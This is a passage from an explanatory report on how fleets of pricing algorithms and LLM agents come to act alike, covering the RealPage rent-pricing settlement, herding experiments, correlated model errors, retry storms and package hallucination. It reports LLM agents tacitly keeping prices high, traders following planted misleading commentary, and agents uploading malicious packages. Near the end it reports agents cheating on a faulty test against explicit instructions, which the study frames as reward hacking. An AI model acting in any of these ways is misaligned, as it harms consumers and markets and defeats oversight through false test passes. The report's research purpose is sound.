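|---|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | Competitors' current private data | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Recent private data | Private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Automatic acceptance | Default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each landlord sets the limits |
| Limits on changes | Rises easier than cuts | The same limits in both directions |
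| Target occupancy out of reach | Lower the target | No lowering the target to support the rent |
| Target occupancy reached | Highest rent among peers | Only the building's own information |

RealPage must not use its existing models to estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also stop surveying landlords for private data and keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can add up to 18 months. RealPage pays no damages or fines and admits no wrongdoing.

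Lawyers disagree on how much the settlement changes. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as usual, but Reed Smith said that the settlement changes the rules for pricing software. RealPage told ProPublica that the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned". In a RealPage press release, the company's lawyer said that the government had agreed to "bless" their legality. On 1 May 2026 the government told the court that the deal fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026).

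The settlement deals most thoroughly with pooled data and the one-way rules. Competing landlords can still use the same models, and RealPage can still train those models on the landlords' older private records. If common rules were enough to align rents among LRO's users, some of that alignment could survive the settlement. The terms may well guide other vendors, but they bind only RealPage, and no court has ruled on whether the old software was legal.

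In a separate case, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. The court declined to treat the alleged conspiracy as ordinary price fixing, which US law forbids whatever its effects. It chose the "rule of reason", which requires a closer look at harms and benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed all their decisions to the algorithm. The government's later complaint did allege direct communication.

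By 15 October 2026 the court had approved the renters' settlements, which total nearly $360 million, Strupp reports. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. If rent on 4.2 million apartments had been $25 a month too high throughout that period, the overcharge would total about $9 billion, and the settlements would cover about 4 percent of it.

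Government cases against landlords have mostly ended in settlements too. A judge approved a federal settlement with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, which also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for the same amount, and a judge approved that deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July the government filed a *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) to settle its claims against Willow Bridge. The District of Columbia has agreed to settle with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the federal deal with RealPage, WSOC-TV reported.

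Some states have gone further than the federal settlement. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them using data from several owners. The same month, California passed a law that covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry. It forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price. Both laws can apply to software that uses only public data. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also moved to restrict rent-setting algorithms.

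### Coordination without a common vendor

Sellers can also arrive at high prices when they use separate programs and share no private data. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published a simulation of competing sellers whose programs started with no information about the market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions, records the profits and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Each program had access to recent prices but could not send messages. After a very large number of rounds, the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level, though below what a monopolist would charge.

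To learn what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly the old price. A price cut therefore brought a brief gain followed by a loss, so neither program had an incentive to undercut the other. Nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts. The simulated sellers faced a stable market and had far more time to learn than most real firms would have, so it is uncertain how often this happens outside a simulation.

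The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) could not observe which stations used pricing algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at local monopolies. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. This pattern suggests weaker competition, because software that simply improved a station's pricing should have raised margins at monopolies too. But the two stations might have bought from the same vendor, so the study cannot establish that independent programs learned to coordinate.

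LLM agents seem to need much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran a similar simulated market in which GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how much more. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The researchers also found evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Both sellers used the same model, so the experiment combines the effects of learning about a competitor and sharing software.

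Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied trading instead of pricing. In their simulations, several Q-learning programs have information about an asset's true value. Each earns more if they all hold back, because aggressive trading quickly makes the price reflect that information. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, much like the sellers in the 2020 simulation.

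When prices were noisy, the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. A program that traded aggressively would sometimes lose money by bad luck, rate that strategy as poor and rarely try it again. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious, even though none was punishing another. This is closer to a shared flaw than to a cartel, and the effect might weaken if traders used different learning methods.

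*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) describes more recent work by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could learn to work together to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Portfolio insurers traded this way in 1987. Such coordination could make prices less stable, whereas landlords' software mostly raised them.

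### When a shared vendor can raise prices

For a pricing vendor to have much influence, its clients must manage a large share of the apartments that tenants choose among. A national share of a tenth is a poor measure of this, because tenants usually look in a few neighbourhoods. The government counted 595 zip codes with at least 1,000 apartments each where five or fewer landlords managed more than half of the apartments. In such places, a vendor needs only a few clients to cover most of the apartments. Its influence is weaker where tenants can easily rent from small landlords or move to newly built apartments.

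The software must raise prices as well as make them more alike. It can do this by factoring in that one client gains when another raises its price, or by using rules that make it easier to raise prices than to cut them. Without either, a shared vendor would make its clients' prices more alike, but they could still be competitive on average.

Enough clients must then follow the recommendations even when they could gain by undercutting. A landlord whose competitors all charge $1,900 could fill a building at $1,850. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, the threat of a price war deterred undercutting. RealPage allegedly used milder methods, mainly accepting recommendations automatically and making managers do extra work to reject them. Those methods probably worked better on landlords who were unsure what to charge than on those who knew they could fill their buildings by charging less.

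## Copying and shared errors among LLM agents in market experiments

Experiments with LLM agents make it easier to tell whether an agent copied the others or made the same mistake on its own, because researchers choose what information each agent gets and can read its stated reasons. Researchers who study hedge funds or landlords have to infer from prices and rents why their programs acted alike.

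### A herding game for professionals and models

In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino published a trading experiment with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran the same experiment on four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta, and Nova Pro from Amazon.

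The asset in the game is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. In each round a computer picks one of eight traders, who can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. All traders see the price and all earlier trades, and the one picked also gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Before the pick, every trader says what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Anyone who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, as traders do in an informational cascade.

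In one version, the price moves quickly because the computer sets it to the value implied by earlier trades. It starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader has a bad signal, it offsets the evidence from that purchase, so the trader values the asset at 50 and should sell. A trader with a good signal values it at about 84 and should buy. Copying earlier trades is never profitable, because the price already reflects what those traders knew.

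In another version, the computer sets prices as if most trades were random, so one purchase raises the price only from 50 to 54. The traders know that earlier trades almost certainly came from people with signals. After several purchases, even a trader with a bad signal can value the asset above its price and expect to profit by copying the earlier buyers.

The table compares the professionals' decisions with the average for the four models. The split of the professionals' trades comes from a later version of the study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026).

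| Decision | Professionals, quick price | LLMs, quick price | Professionals, slow price | LLMs, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – of these, with the majority of earlier trades | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
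| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against own signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd in either version, and the professionals rarely did. Much of the professionals' odd behaviour was refusing to trade or trading against the majority. People and models therefore differed greatly in how often they used their own signals, but by only about five or six percentage points in how often they clearly copied others.

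Hansen and Lee call a decision rational when the trader follows their own signal. This definition overstates how well the models traded when the price adjusted slowly to earlier trades. Copying those trades would have paid in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. In one session, the earlier decisions were four purchases, one sale and one refusal to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on the first and sell on the second. Hansen and Lee calculate that, given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so Claude should have bought in both cases.

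In about 63 percent of the written explanations, the agent had taken the shortcut of valuing the asset from its own signal alone. Llama 3 rarely described its reasoning that way, but it did not follow the crowd either.

The shortcut also explains why the models sometimes traded against the majority. An agent that ignores earlier trades never values the asset above 70, so it sells once the price passes 70, even with a good signal. Agents that take this shortcut look independent because they aren't following anyone, but they would all make the same bad sale at the same price.

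In a third version, the price stays at 50, much as in cascade theory. The models followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time, although copying would have been profitable in 38 percent of their decisions. They gave up profit, but their trades kept revealing new information to later traders.

Hansen and Lee told some models to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, and others to act as perfectly rational agents using all available information, but neither role changed their behaviour much. The models did copy when an instruction stated outright, in the rounds where it was true, that following the herd was the best choice. With a slow price, they then herded profitably in 47 percent of decisions, out of the 82 percent in which herding would have been profitable, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Nova Pro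 still never copied in this version.

Hansen and Lee treat these hints as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would do. This overstates what tuning could achieve, since no firm knows in advance when the crowd is right. But a firm that trains agents on their trading profits will reward them for using the information in other people's trades. The models' reluctance to copy came mostly from neglecting useful information, so it may well disappear as trading agents improve.

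### Markets where agents followed the trend

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found behaviour closer to copying. In each market, 20 agents using the same model traded a share for 20 rounds, and different markets used different models. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, while cash earned 5 percent. At the end, the experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price, set so that a share was always worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14.

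The agents forecast prices mostly by assuming recent changes would continue, and they traded on those forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. When bubbles formed, as they did in some markets, the agents wrote in their notes about chasing the trend and riding the bubble. Instructions discouraging these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger.

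An agent that buys because the price has risen is copying others only if it treats the rise as a clue to what they know or plan. An agent trying to ride a bubble probably does this. In Hansen and Lee's game, each agent had a private signal of known accuracy, and a computer set the price by formula. Ouyang and Sui's agents had no private information and set the price themselves, so recent prices were their best clue to what the others would do next.

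Other results are just as sensitive to the set-up. Hansen and Lee cite an experiment by Muntoni in which LLM agents produced prices that were steadier and closer to the asset's true value than those people produced, but the result did not hold up when the model settings and instructions changed. LLM agents did herd less than people in one well-specified game, where following the crowd meant overriding a clear private signal, but the evidence doesn't show that they herd less in general.

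### Copies that disagreed about a run on a fund

A run on an investment fund depends on what investors expect one another to do. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put LLM agents in this situation. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can choose to withdraw $1 now or stay invested. The fund must sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it pays out, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

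Suppose the fund's investments will return 20 percent. An investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody leaves, but only about 79 cents if the other 29 all leave. Staying is the better choice if fewer than 20 of them leave. Everyone should leave if the return is negative and stay if it is above about 53 percent. In between, either choice makes sense for investors who expect everyone else to make it too.

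Anand and colleagues gave identical instructions to 30 copies of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy decided once whether to stay or leave, without seeing the others' choices. All 30 agreed when the return was very low or very high, but they split at returns in between. With a return of 10 percent, some copies expected the others to stay and stayed too. The rest expected caution, gave even odds or considered only the worst case, and left.

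Bad arithmetic does not seem to explain the split, because in a similar test in which the fund could default, the copies worked out almost perfectly how many departures would make staying unprofitable. Anand and colleagues had also set the model's randomness to its minimum. The problem had more than one defensible answer, so tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to lead copies to different beliefs. Copies of the same model can therefore act differently even with the same instructions.

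The copies became more predictable when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the return. Each now reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cut-off. When the true return was 10 percent, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed, even though they all reasoned the same way.

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning programs. When the fund could default, these programs learned from occasional total losses to avoid staying, even at returns where staying was clearly better on average, and nearly all of them ended up leaving. LLM agents hardly changed their behaviour when default became possible, because they compared average payoffs instead of learning from bad luck. A regulator who knows only that funds use "AI" would not know which reaction to expect.

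The split among the LLM agents is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real run on a fund, because they had nobody to copy. Real investors may hear about the first withdrawals and follow them. LLM agents that set prices over many rounds have kept them high partly to avoid a price war, so repeated contact can lead agents to act alike even if they would differ in a single decision.

The wording of the instructions also changed the group's choices. When Anand and colleagues removed the fund from the instructions and called the choices A and B, more copies expected the others to stay, and fewer chose the option that meant leaving. A vendor that writes one set of instructions for all its clients could unintentionally shift many of their decisions in one direction.

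### How often models make the same mistake

Hansen and Lee produced a shared error by changing the colours of the signals in their game, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When red meant good news and green meant bad, against the usual convention, Claude 3.5 sold on good news and bought on bad news in every decision. All the simulated traders using that model made the same mistake without copying one another. Claude 3.7, a newer version from the same company, handled the new colours without trouble.

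The new colours also led some agents, mainly those using Llama 3, to follow the crowd, although nothing in their instructions recommended it. Averaged over the four models, herding rose from zero to about 9 percent of decisions with a slow price. The professionals herded in about 6 percent of decisions under the original colours. With a fixed price, the models' herding rose to 22 percent. How often the models copied therefore depended partly on how the signals were labelled.

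Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* summarises their result as models agreeing on incorrect answers roughly 60 percent of the time, which they linked to shared architectures. For comparison, two models that both get a four-option question wrong would agree one time in three if they chose among the wrong options at random.

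Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. That is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another's work, because the checker may accept mistakes it would have made itself. But some of the increase could come from the tests. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still get wrong will be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, and good models would "fail" those in the same way.

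*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, published in September 2026, studied trades rather than test questions. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price-value gap could explain.

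For example, suppose a model usually buys one share for every dollar by which an asset is underpriced. If the asset is worth $120 and costs $100, the model would usually buy 20 shares. If it buys 26, perhaps because analysts are enthusiastic, the underpricing doesn't explain the extra 6. The researchers compared these unexplained amounts for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes between chatbots' answers. Capability and having the same provider together accounted for 48 or 58 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the capability measure, but having the same provider had no detectable effect. Averaging any number of such models could reduce the variance of the residual only from 0.021 to 0.010. That implies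 a correlation of nearly 0.5, which makes even a very large group of agents equivalent to about two independent ones.

The leftovers are not necessarily errors, since two traders who both pay sensible attention to analysts will also have correlated leftovers. A higher correlation also doesn't prove that capable models reason more alike. Suppose two models both buy 6 extra shares when analysts are enthusiastic, but one of them also adds or subtracts up to 20 shares at random. The correlation between them will be low. Without the randomness it would be high, even though neither model's response to analysts had changed. Weak models probably answer more erratically, which could explain part of the trend.

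The usual significance tests also overstate how certain the results are, because they treat the 21 pairs of models as independent evidence. Each model appears in 6 of those pairs, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data.

The finding that buying models from different companies doesn't reduce correlation is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but its text reports seven. Whichever seven the researchers used, only three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company, which is too few to establish the finding.

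### When LLM traders improved prices

The same study then let LLM agents trade with one another and with "noise traders", simulated investors who buy and sell random amounts. The market had one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 a third of the way through each simulation and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. The agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value. When they bought more than they sold, the price rose. Each simulation used only one language model, and the researchers ran each set-up five times.

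With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as LLM agents replaced noise traders. In markets made up entirely of LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The least capable of these models did best because it responded most strongly to mispricing. Gemini's orders grew by about 1.5 shares for every dollar of mispricing, and Sonnet's by about 1.15. Acting alike helped here because all the agents pushed the price towards the same correct value.

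Noise traders are an easy standard to beat, though, because they trade without regard to the asset's value. Almost any program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would have improved the price. The result shows that the models could use a good signal, but not that they would do better than the professionals and algorithms already in real markets.

### The same market with misleading commentary

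The researchers next gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round, all drawn from one pool. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, the LLM agents still kept prices closer to the true value than noise traders did, and every order the LLM agents placed pushed the price toward that value.

In the other condition, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. With more LLM agents, the price now moved further from the true value. In markets without noise traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, the most capable model.

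Simple obedience to the commentary could explain much of this, without any subtle misjudgment of the market that only similar models share. Suppose the estimate is $120 and the price is $100. An agent that accepts the commentary lowers its estimate to between $92 and $96 and sells, although the asset is worth $120. If every agent does this, the price will settle more than a fifth below the true value and stay there.

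The experiment therefore tests gullibility better than it tests correlation. The researchers did not give different comments to different agents, so they can't say how much of the damage would have disappeared if the agents had been misled in different directions. They had no human traders for comparison, and people who read the same claim eight times a round might believe it too. They also ran each set-up only three times, too few to judge how much the size of the effect varies.

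The agents' obedience still matters in practice because real commentary often tells readers what to buy or sell, and an attacker could write it for agents to find. An agent that treats text from the market as an instruction has a serious weakness, whether or not other agents share it. If only one agent has this weakness, it mostly loses its own money, but if many do, their trades move the price.

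The models in these tests are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing that eight comments from one pool are not eight independent opinions. But the study's trend predicts that better models will act more alike, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The simulations cannot settle this, because they compare only three models and the best of the three was misled the most.

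The study's mathematical appendix gives another reason using several companies' models might not be enough. All the agents began with the same cash and number of shares, so they reached their limits and had to stop buying or selling at about the same time. Market makers had a similar problem in May 2010, when they used different programs but had similar limits.

### Reading the same documents

False commentary is an extreme case of a common signal. Many agents look up documents before they act, and agents that use the same search tool will often find the same ones. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, ICLR workshop paper, 2026) varied how many documents the agents had in common. The agents all saw the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, followed the same cautious risk rules, and could not communicate.

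The average correlation between the agents' actions was 0.04 when they shared no documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. If the same correlations held in a very large fleet, the effective number of agents would fall from about 25 to about 2.4. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, and their individual profits did not consistently improve.

Song's experiment isolates the effect of information better than the misleading commentary does, because Song changed the overlap between the agents' documents in steps and did not need to make the documents false. The results also suggest that shared prices alone did little to make these agents act alike. But even when the agents read identical documents, their actions differed widely. The experiment used past prices, which the agents' trades could not change, so it measures how similar the trades were but not how they would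 have affected a real market.

### What real investors did with AI advice

ChatGPT outages provide the nearest thing to an experiment on real markets. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 outages, all in US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages, which suggests that a noticeable number of them were using ChatGPT when they traded.

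Stocks also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A single common pattern explained 11 percent of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17 percent at normal times. When ChatGPT was working, price changes that followed small investors' selling tended to reverse within days. He concludes that ChatGPT was spreading a common overreaction. Investors would not have been copying one another, because each could have received a similar answer in private.

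The evidence is suggestive, but its link to ChatGPT's advice is indirect because the study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. If ChatGPT's answers had put small investors on the same side of the market, the imbalance between their purchases and sales should have shrunk during outages. The imbalance did not change detectably, although it became less steady. Outages also reduced trading, and calmer markets may have contributed to that drop.

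Whether similar advice is dangerous depends on what it recommends. Baldinger (November 2026) found that AI advice moved real investors towards index funds, which hold a small part of every company in an index. More people own the same investments as a result, but each is less exposed to trouble at any one company. A household that owns an index fund without borrowing can wait out a fall in prices, unlike the funds of August 2007.

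Other evidence points to narrower portfolios. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models favoured large companies whose shares had recently risen, chose mainly stocks with a lot of media attention, and did not spread the money widely. Investors who followed this advice would crowd into the same popular stocks without earning detectably higher returns. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, because a person who asks how to invest their savings may get a different answer from one who asks which stocks to buy.

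Professional funds provide a counterexample. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds using AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds. Their data go back to the early 2010s, so much of this AI was older than today's language models. Unlike households asking a free chatbot for advice, funds also have a reason to differ from each other, since a strategy that everyone uses stops making money.

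### How agents can copy less and still err together

Unlike copying, shared errors don't require contact between agents. An agent could therefore play Hansen and Lee's game perfectly and still fail at the same time as every other copy of its model.

In the cascade example, each signal was right two times in three. A crowd that copied was wrong one time in five, while a majority of 101 independent agents was wrong about three times in ten thousand. Now suppose those 101 agents ignore one another but all use the same model, which reads every signal backwards on 5 percent of days. The majority will be wrong about 5 percent of the time, and adding another thousand agents won't help.

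These agents still do better than the ones that copied, so not copying is an advantage. They would lose that advantage if the flaw affected more than about 20 percent of days. Assuming that their errors are independent would also greatly understate the risk, putting it at 0.03 percent instead of 5 percent.

A modest piece of public news can break a cascade among agents that copy each other. Agents that share a flawed model would misread that news too, and more news would only make them more confident. But one correction to the model could fix all of them, whereas the copying agents can fall into a new cascade the next day.

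Watching other traders can help an agent notice its own mistake. In Hansen and Lee's game, an agent that read the colours backwards would have sold while better-informed traders bought, and the rising price would have been a warning. Most of the models paid little attention to such evidence. The warning also works only if the other traders don't have the same flaw. If most of the market uses the same model, the agents' selling lowers the price, which then seems to confirm the error to any agent that checks it.

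## Agent fleets outside markets

Trading programs affect one another through the price. LLM agents that write code or book appointments have no single number like that, but they share servers with limited capacity, records such as code repositories, and sometimes a view of what other agents have done.

Outside markets, the best-documented failures involve ordinary automated programs, while most of what researchers know about LLM agents comes from experiments.

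### Retry storms

In a retry storm, many programs repeat their failed requests and keep the server overloaded. Suppose a server that can handle 500 requests a second rejects requests from 10,000 agents, and every agent tries again after exactly 60 seconds. The server accepts 500 of the 10,000 simultaneous requests and rejects the other 9,500, which are all sent again a minute later. The last agents get through after 20 minutes, although the server is idle for most of that time. If the agents had spread their retries at random over one minute, the server would have received about 167 requests a second and handled them all within that minute.

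Retries can also multiply when programs call one another in a chain. If an agent, the service it calls and that service's link to a database each try three times, one failed task can result in 27 requests to the database. When each refusal leads to more than one new request, the feedback gain g is above 1, and the load grows until the programs stop retrying or someone intervenes.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet services for other companies, described such a storm during an outage on 12 September 2025. A new version of its dashboard, where customers manage their settings, had a bug that made it repeatedly send the same request. The requests overwhelmed the service that checks what each user may do. When engineers restarted that service, everyone's dashboard logged in again at once and made the service unstable again. Adding capacity did not restore the dashboard, and one attempted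 repair made the problem worse. The outage lasted 75 minutes. Cloudflare said it would have been easier to diagnose if engineers could have told retries from new requests. The company planned to add random delays to the dashboard's retries.

Two causes of herding combined here. The dashboards all ran the same faulty software, and they all reacted to the state of one service.

A storm can also outlast the fault that started it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the aftermath of an October 2025 database failure at Amazon's cloud business. Once the database was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its connection to each of them. There were so many servers that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. The system stopped making progress, and engineers took three hours to clear the backlog by limiting new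 work and restarting parts of the system.

OpenAI had a disruption of about half an hour on 4 March 2026, after a safety mechanism paused some changes to how the company assigned computers to its models. Other programs kept adding changes to the queue based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the models' computers out of service.

None of these three accounts identifies LLM agents as a cause. Padhi (2026), in *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices*, warns that autonomous agents make retry storms more likely, but this is a conjecture. It is plausible because copies of an agent will often wait the same amount of time before retrying, whether a programmer set the wait or the model chose a round number. But LLM agents also take varying amounts of time over each step, which should spread their requests out a little.

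GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's software code, said that AI-assisted and agentic work was driving much of its rapid growth in traffic, and reported nine incidents of degraded service in May 2026. In August, Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported that a new peak in traffic had caused an outage. (A commit is a saved change to code.) But a server can run out of capacity simply because it has more users, and nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were acting in step.

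### Agents choosing between two servers

Experiments provide better evidence that LLM agents make the same choices at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could finish six jobs per round and server B two, so a good split would have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

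In one version, all the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, first chose server A. The ten that A turned away then all switched to server B, which had been idle, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. Only 14 jobs were done after three rounds. All 12 groups did exactly the same thing. When the agents couldn't see the request counts, those rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

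The agents could do badly even when their information was correct and useful. In another test, nine jobs remained with one round left. A had just recovered from a failure, and the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request there. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A. When all of them did, A finished six jobs and B finished none, although sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have finished eight. Each agent at A had a two-in-three chance of success, but a lone agent at B would have been certain to succeed.

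The agents had the same tendency to pick A because their instructions were identical. They could not have copied one another, since they chose at the same time and could not see one another's choices. To test this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to the instructions without saying what it was for. Groups using GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 7.25 jobs when every agent got a different number, up from 6. When all nine agents got the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did best with different numbers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever the number.

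Agents can also block one another completely. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses an old computer science puzzle in which five diners sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. Programs get stuck the same way when each has locked a file that another needs.

When five copies of a model acted at once, they got stuck in 25 percent of games with GPT-5.2 and 90 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose moves at random got stuck in 13 percent, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance. The copies' similarity was a large part of the problem, since several models never got stuck when their copies took turns. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 percent of games when taking turns, mostly because its agents waited too much. Gemini's rate fell from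 90 to 10 percent when there were ten agents instead of five.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may solve the puzzle easily. But the server experiment used models from late 2026, and most of them still crowded onto one server.

### The same invented package

Programmers and LLM agents install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

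The best-known study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 models and around 40,000 programming questions, according to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026). To test whether the invented package names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced them, ten times each. About 43 percent of the invented names reappeared in all ten runs, while 39 percent never reappeared.

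Repetition matters because a registry lets almost anyone publish a package under an unused name. If 500 agents each invent a different package name, an attacker who publishes malicious code under one of those names can reach only one agent, but if they all invent the same name, a single malicious package can reach all 500. *PackMonitor* warns that attackers could collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them in advance.

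An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can look for another. This gives it some protection that a person reading a chatbot's answer lacks. But once somebody registers the name, the installation succeeds and the protection disappears. A check that the package exists would also pass, making the mistaken name seem correct.

How often current agents invent package names is uncertain. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that about a quarter of the Python packages recommended by eight models did not exist. Some of those models were tiny by current standards, and the best models probably invent far fewer. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that rates and patterns also vary with programming language and model size. The 43 percent figure is therefore good evidence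 that copies of a model can repeat an invented name, but a poor estimate of how often a modern fleet would. It also comes from asking the same model again, so it doesn't measure how often models from different companies would invent the same name.

Attacks that exploit invented names are a known danger, but these studies measure the models' errors, not any resulting damage. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, report a separate incident in which AI agents themselves uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to a public registry on 11 May 2026. They infer from the packages that the agents were OpenAI's. The incident suggests that a fleet can quickly damage a shared record, but it doesn't show whether the agents copied one another or each pursued the same task.

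### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that work on the same code can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected every correct solution. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test, which its instructions explicitly forbade.

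Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of each member's previous submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if its code passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Those agents all used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models reacted less strongly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A fleet's vulnerability to this kind of copying therefore depends a good deal on the model.

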